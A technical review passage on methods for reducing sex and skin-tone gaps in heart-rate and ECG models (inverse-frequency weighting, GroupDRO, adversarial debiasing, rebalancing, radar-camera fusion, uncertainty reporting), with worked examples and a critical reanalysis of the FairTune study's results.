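A small example shows how the three main training remedies differ. Suppose a heart-rate model can add only one correction, $c$, to all its readings. Men supply 80% of the training recordings and need no correction. Women supply 20%, and their readings are 10 beats per minute too low. Women's recordings are also noisier, which adds 20 to their squared error whatever the correction. The training losses are

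$$L_{\text{men}} = c^2, \qquad L_{\text{women}} = (10 - c)^2 + 20.$$

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all recordings, $0.8\,L_{\text{men}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{women}}$. The correction that minimises this average is 2, which suits men but leaves women with a loss of 84.

Inverse-frequency weighting gives each recording $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{2 f_{g(i)}},$$

where $f_{g(i)}$ is the share of recordings from that person's group. Men's recordings get a weight of 0.625 and women's 2.5, so each sex counts for half of the total and the best correction becomes 5.

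Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss of the worst-off group, $\max_g L_g$. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give each group a weight, then repeatedly multiply it by $e^{\eta L_g}$ and rescale the weights to add up to 1. With equal weights, a correction of 5 and a step size $\eta$ of 0.01, one step raises women's weight from 0.50 to 0.55. The weights settle at 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men, and the correction settles at 6.

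| Training | Correction | Loss, men | Loss, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 4 | 84 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | 5 | 25 | 45 |
| GroupDRO | 6 | 36 | 36 |

Both methods lower women's loss but raise men's. If noise added 150 to women's loss instead of 20, GroupDRO would set the correction to 10. Compared with inverse-frequency weighting, this would lower women's loss by 25 and raise men's by 75, without reducing the 150 due to noise.

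Adversarial debiasing works on the embedding. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict a person's group from it, and the main model learns to predict heart rate while keeping the adversary unsure:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} - \lambda H, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the adversary gives to group $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $H$ is 0.69 when the adversary is split evenly between two groups and 0.33 when it is 90% sure. This can help if a model uses sex as a shortcut to a diagnosis that happened to be more common in one sex in the training data. In the heart-rate example it would do harm. A model that could recognise women's recordings could add 10 to those alone, for losses of 0 and 20, which is better for both sexes than any row of the table. Adversarial debiasing removes the information it would need.

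All three methods need group labels during training but not afterwards. Most PPG datasets have no skin tone labels, so developers can't yet use these methods to narrow gaps between skin tones, where the optical evidence of a problem is strongest.

GroupDRO can also fail in large networks. Sagawa and colleagues trained large networks to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs. Blond men appeared in only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. With standard settings, ordinary training and GroupDRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group, because each network had fitted its training images almost perfectly and left little loss to reweight. With a strong penalty on large parameters, GroupDRO scored 86.7% on the worst group and ordinary training scored 37.8%. Average accuracy was 93.5% for GroupDRO and 95.8% for ordinary training. A network with millions of parameters can probably fit the recordings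 of 15 watch wearers just as closely.

### A test of all three on heart rate

*FairTune* (Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues, 2025) applied the three remedies to a 19-million-parameter version of GPT-PPG. The study fine-tuned the model on one of three datasets, PPG-DaLiA (watch), BUT PPG (phone) or MIMIC (hospital monitor), and tested it on the other two without refitting. It is one of the few studies to test a PPG model this way.

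Their version of GroupDRO is cruder than the original. It gives the sex with the larger loss a weight of $1 + \eta$ and the other a weight of 1, so a gap of 0.1 beats per minute has the same effect on the weights as a gap of 10. Their formula for adversarial debiasing adds the entropy term instead of subtracting it, which would reward the model when the adversary is confident. This is probably a misprint, because their description has the correct sign.

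The table gives the average error and then the gap between the sexes, both in beats per minute.

| Trained on → tested on | Untreated | Inverse frequency | GroupDRO | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaLiA → BUT PPG | 19.2 / 2.36 | 13.4 / 1.30 | 15.5 / 0.68 | 14.5 / 0.70 |
| DaLiA → MIMIC | 24.7 / 0.80 | 22.7 / 1.06 | 22.5 / 1.20 | 22.7 / 1.16 |
| BUT PPG → DaLiA | 17.6 / 6.99 | 17.7 / 6.86 | 18.2 / 7.12 | 19.5 / 7.15 |
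| BUT PPG → MIMIC | 24.7 / 0.85 | 24.6 / 0.86 | 20.1 / 1.90 | 24.9 / 0.89 |
| MIMIC → BUT PPG | 18.7 / 4.93 | 29.6 / 3.76 | 37.0 / 2.03 | 27.2 / 4.85 |
| MIMIC → DaLiA | 35.0 / 6.75 | 25.2 / 7.59 | 42.2 / 7.33 | 36.5 / 8.01 |

With the remedies, the gap widened in 11 of the 18 comparisons, although four of those increases were below 0.2 beats per minute. This contradicts Panchumarthi and colleagues' statement that the remedies consistently reduced the gap across all the transfers. The largest of the four model sizes had a wider gap than the smallest in three transfers and a narrower one in the other three, which contradicts their statement that larger models consistently made the gaps worse.

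Some gaps narrow because the model becomes less accurate for both groups. When the model moved from MIMIC to BUT PPG, GroupDRO cut the gap between men and women from 4.93 to 2.03, but men's error rose from 16.2 to 36.1 and women's from 21.1 to 37.9. When the model moved from BUT PPG to MIMIC, GroupDRO more than doubled the gap but lowered the error for both sexes by at least 4 beats per minute. A hospital would prefer the second result, even though the gap grew.

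Only the transfer from DaLiA to BUT PPG shows a clear improvement in both measures, and rebalancing is unlikely to have caused it. Women supplied 54% of the DaLiA windows, so inverse-frequency weighting changed the weights only to 0.92 and 1.09. That change seems too small to explain a drop of nearly 6 beats per minute in average error. The untreated model's 95% interval ran from 12.6 to 25.9, so its results probably varied a lot between training runs.

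### Whether the models measured heart rate at all

Errors of 17 to 25 beats per minute are large enough to ask whether the transferred models did better than a constant guess. Panchumarthi and colleagues give the quartiles of heart rate for each sex. If heart rates follow a normal distribution, always guessing the median gives an average error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \frac{Q_3 - Q_1}{1.349} \approx 0.59\,(Q_3 - Q_1),$$

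where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the lower and upper quartiles. For men in DaLiA these are 73.4 and 110.2, so guessing would be wrong by about 21.8 beats per minute. The next table compares such guesses with an untreated model that had the lowest average error on each test set.

| Test set | Guess, women | Model, women | Guess, men | Model, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaLiA | 13.9 | 14.4 | 21.8 | 21.4 |
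| BUT PPG | 7.7 | 21.1 | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| MIMIC | 18.6 | 25.1 | 16.2 | 24.2 |

By this estimate, none of the 24 results in the first table, treated or untreated, beat guessing the dataset's median heart rate for everyone. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a transferred model has no access to the new dataset's median. But the poor results explain the gap of 7 beats per minute between the sexes on DaLiA, which is about what we would expect if the model gave everyone a similar value and men's heart rates varied more. Reweighting the sexes could not remove such a gap, because the model would first have to measure heart rate.

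The claim that fine-tuning lowered errors by 74% to 80% is not supported, because the fine-tuned model was compared with a pre-trained model that had never learned to output a heart rate. The pre-trained model's error on DaLiA was 89.5 beats per minute, close to the average heart rate, so its outputs may have been near zero.

The short windows are one likely reason for the poor results. Panchumarthi and colleagues cut every recording, including BUT PPG's ten-second ones, into one-second pieces. At 75 beats a minute, a beat lasts 0.8 seconds, so only a quarter of the pieces contain two pulse peaks. Below 60 beats a minute, no part of the beat repeats within the window, and the network has to estimate the rate from the shape of less than one beat. GPT-PPG also transfers poorly with other settings. Kataria and colleagues report errors of 20.2 beats per minute from DaLiA to BUT PPG and 24.9 in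 the other direction.

When Panchumarthi and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, the errors were lower, at 4.3 beats per minute on DaLiA, 9.9 on BUT PPG and 9.8 on MIMIC. The BUT PPG result is still no better than guessing. On MIMIC, where the model clearly worked, GroupDRO halved the gap between women and men from 2.62 to 1.32, but errors rose for both women (8.8 to 10.9) and men (11.4 to 12.2). Inverse-frequency weighting did best on DaLiA, where it narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.30 without reducing average accuracy.

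Even that gain could be due to chance, because DaLiA has only 15 wearers, or about eight women and seven men if their recordings were equally long. If people's average errors had a standard deviation of 3 beats per minute, as in the earlier example, the gap between women and men would be uncertain by about 3 beats per minute either way. The published interval for the untreated transfer from BUT PPG to DaLiA is so narrow (6.86 to 7.12) that it probably reflects differences between training runs rather than between people.

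### Equal numbers of women and men

Kataria and colleagues, a group that includes most of the *FairTune* team, later varied the sex balance of the training data directly. They trained four models on MIMIC or BUT PPG, with women supplying 20%, 50% or 80% of a fixed number of windows. They then tested each model on equal numbers of windows from women and men in all three datasets.

Balancing women and men in the training data gave the smallest gap between them in 7 of the 24 combinations of model, training set and test set, and the lowest average error in 5. A ratio chosen at random from the three tested would be expected to come first 8 times on each measure. On DaLiA, raising women's share of the fine-tuning data from 20% to 80% always changed the gap by less than 0.6 beats per minute, so having too few women in that data can't be the main cause of the gap there.

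Women had higher errors than men on DaLiA in every setting, by 2 to 15 beats per minute, whereas *FairTune* found the reverse. One possible reason is that some of these models actually measured heart rate. Chronos-2, a general time-series model, had an average error of 5 to 6 beats per minute on DaLiA after training on MIMIC. If it was measuring heart rate, its gap of about 3 beats per minute between women and men would reflect how hard each person's signal was to read, for example because of movement or a loose strap, rather than how widely heart rates varied.

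That doesn't explain the results for GPT-PPG, which was worse than guessing in both studies. After balanced training on BUT PPG, its error on DaLiA was 27.3 beats per minute, and its error was 14.3 beats per minute higher for women than for men. The quartiles in *FairTune* show that men's heart rates varied more, so a poor model should have done worse for men. The two analyses may have used different windows from the same 15 people, or the labels for women and men may have been swapped in one of them. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the labels would be easy to check.

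Kataria and colleagues also tested four pre-trained models without fine-tuning, predicting each heart rate from the most similar labelled examples. On DaLiA, all four models still had higher errors for women than for men, by 0.9 to 4.3 beats per minute. The cause may therefore lie in the recordings, the embeddings or the small sample of wearers, and rebalancing the fine-tuning data addresses none of these.

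### Teaching a model about age and sex

Adversarial debiasing tries to remove information about a person's group. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, do the opposite. They pre-trained an ECG model on normal recordings from a Shanghai hospital with a combined loss,

$$L = L_{\text{restore}} + L_{\text{trend}} + L_{\text{attributes}}.$$

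In pre-training, the network was trained to fill in hidden stretches of the ten-second ECG trace and of single heartbeats, to rebuild the trace with the help of a smoothed version, and to predict the patient's age, sex, heart rate and standard ECG intervals. It was then trained to recognise 116 types of finding, using a loss that gives more weight to the findings present in a recording, while continuing the pre-training tasks.

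A network trained from scratch had an AUROC of 0.940 for common findings and 0.858 for rare ones. The new method raised these to 0.969 and 0.947, narrowing the gap from 8.2 points to 2.2. Without further training, it also raised the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.854 on unusual cases from another Shanghai hospital. But the rare test set has only 386 ECGs for 43 types of finding, or about nine per type.

This gap is between diseases, not groups of people. The AUROC was 0.8 points higher in men than in women. It was about 0.88 in children under ten, compared with more than 0.90 in people aged 10 to 90. Huang and colleagues don't break down the results by age or sex for the network trained from scratch, so their results don't show whether the method narrowed either gap.

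They also describe predicting age and sex as a way to make the embeddings independent of both. But training a network to predict sex favors embeddings that retain that information, and their network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of normal ECGs. The method could still help because what counts as a normal ECG depends on age and sex. A model that can infer both from the trace can apply the right standard to each recording, much as the heart-rate model corrects only women's readings. This addresses real differences in physiology, but it requires accurate records of age and sex, and the model could still use these traits as a shortcut.

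### Recording more people

Reweighting a small group repeats the same people, whereas recruiting adds new ones. If six of Pulse-PPG's 120 people belonged to a minority group, inverse-frequency weighting would make them count as much as the other 114. A standard formula for the effective number of people under weights $w_i$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2},$$

which gives about 23 here. An average over all 120 people would be as uncertain as one over 23 equally weighted people, and the network could learn the quirks of six wearers as if they were typical of the group.

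Sagawa and colleagues saw this problem in an image task whose smallest group had 56 training pictures. Even with GroupDRO and a strong penalty, accuracy in that group was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group. They added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to be tuned, so the amount added for a group of 100 is three times that for a group of 900. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

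New recordings can fix a shortage of examples or cover conditions missing from the old data, such as wrist recordings from people with dark skin while they move. They are slow and expensive to collect. EXAKT, the English oximeter study, took more than two years to recruit 150 patients in its darkest skin-tone band. More recordings of the same quality also can't reduce a sensor's noise, although they would show more precisely how large the problem is.

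### Changing the sensor

Software can use only the differences that reach it. If two people with different heart rates produce the same signal, any program will give them the same reading. For a true value $y$, a signal $s$ and any predictor $f$,

$$E\big[(y - f(s))^2\big] \ge E\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid s)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about $y$ that remains for someone who knows the signal perfectly. In the heart-rate example, it is the 20 in women's loss. A pre-trained model can fill in a lost beat from the beats around it, but if noise hides the whole recording, it can only fill in what is typical of other people.

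Extra information has to come from a longer recording or a different measurement. For example, correcting an oximeter's calibration requires a separate reading of skin tone. *CardiacMamba* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines a camera with radar that detects tiny chest movements with each heartbeat. Radar doesn't depend on how much light the skin reflects, so it could help when dark skin gives the camera a weak signal.

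Wu and colleagues used recordings from 91 volunteers, of whom 28 had light skin, 49 medium and 14 dark. Each volunteer had six 30-second sessions in front of both sensors. The table gives average heart-rate errors in beats per minute.

| Method | Sensor | Error, everyone | Gap, light and dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysNet | Camera | 8.06 | 2.22 |
| Simple frequency analysis | Radar | 13.51 | 1.32 |
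| Earlier model by Vilesov and colleagues | Both | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| CardiacMamba | Both | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| CardiacMamba's camera-only version | Camera | 1.20 | Not reported |

The two combined models have the smallest gaps, but the radar may not be the reason. The camera-only version of CardiacMamba already had an average error of 1.20, so most of the improvement over PhysNet came from a better network. Wu and colleagues don't report that version's gap between light and dark skin, which would show how adding radar affects fairness. When they trained the combined model and then removed one sensor, the error was 1.2 with the camera alone and 11 with the radar alone, so the model relied mainly on the camera.

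The gaps are also uncertain because only 14 volunteers had dark skin. The radar-only method had a gap of 1.32, although pigment shouldn't affect radar. Either the groups differed in something else, such as how still they sat, or a gap of that size can arise by chance. If it can arise by chance, the difference between 0.67 and 0.26 means little.

A second sensor adds cost and introduces its own errors. Radar is sensitive to sideways movement, and its data are harder to collect than video. It also can't replace light for measuring blood oxygen, because chest wall movement doesn't reveal how much oxygen the blood carries. For oximeters, a light source with a narrower spectrum, such as a laser, addresses the likely cause more directly.

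### Reporting uncertainty and withholding readings

If a device can't get a better signal, it can at least show how uncertain a reading is. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for all PPG models. Suppose a doctor treats systolic pressures above 140 mmHg and the device reads 146. If its errors have a standard deviation of 3 mmHg, the chance that the true pressure is above 140 is about 98%. If the standard deviation is 8 mmHg, the chance is only about 77%, and the doctor might repeat the measurement or use a cuff. Showing the uncertainty doesn't make the reading more accurate, but it makes a poor signal less likely to lead to the wrong treatment.

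This works only if the stated uncertainty is right. Harris and colleagues warn that doctors become too confident when an interval labelled 95% contains the true value only 80% of the time. An overall average can hide this problem in a small group. If the intervals contain the true value for 97% of readings from 90% of patients and 77% of readings from the other 10%, overall coverage is still 95%. Developers therefore need to check the intervals separately in each group, which again requires group labels and enough people.

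A device can also withhold low-confidence readings. This replaces some wrong readings with missing ones, and a group with weaker signals will get fewer readings, as happened with the blood-pressure app in Nigeria. The benefit can also go mostly to the group that was already better served. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this in five image and text datasets. In a task about pairs of sentences, withholding the least certain half of the answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst-served group, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

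In the celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst-served group fell as the model withheld more answers, because it often gave high confidence scores to its mistakes about that group, so they were among the last answers withheld. A watch could have a similar problem during a walk. Steps produce a strong, regular signal, and a model that mistakes it for the pulse may report high confidence. If this happens more often to people whose pulse signal is weak, withholding uncertain readings will leave their worst errors in place.

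Jones and colleagues found that withholding uncertain answers improved accuracy in every group after they had used GroupDRO to make accuracy similar across groups. Developers of physiological models should therefore compare the groups' errors before they add such a filter, and afterwards report the share of each group's readings that the filter withholds.
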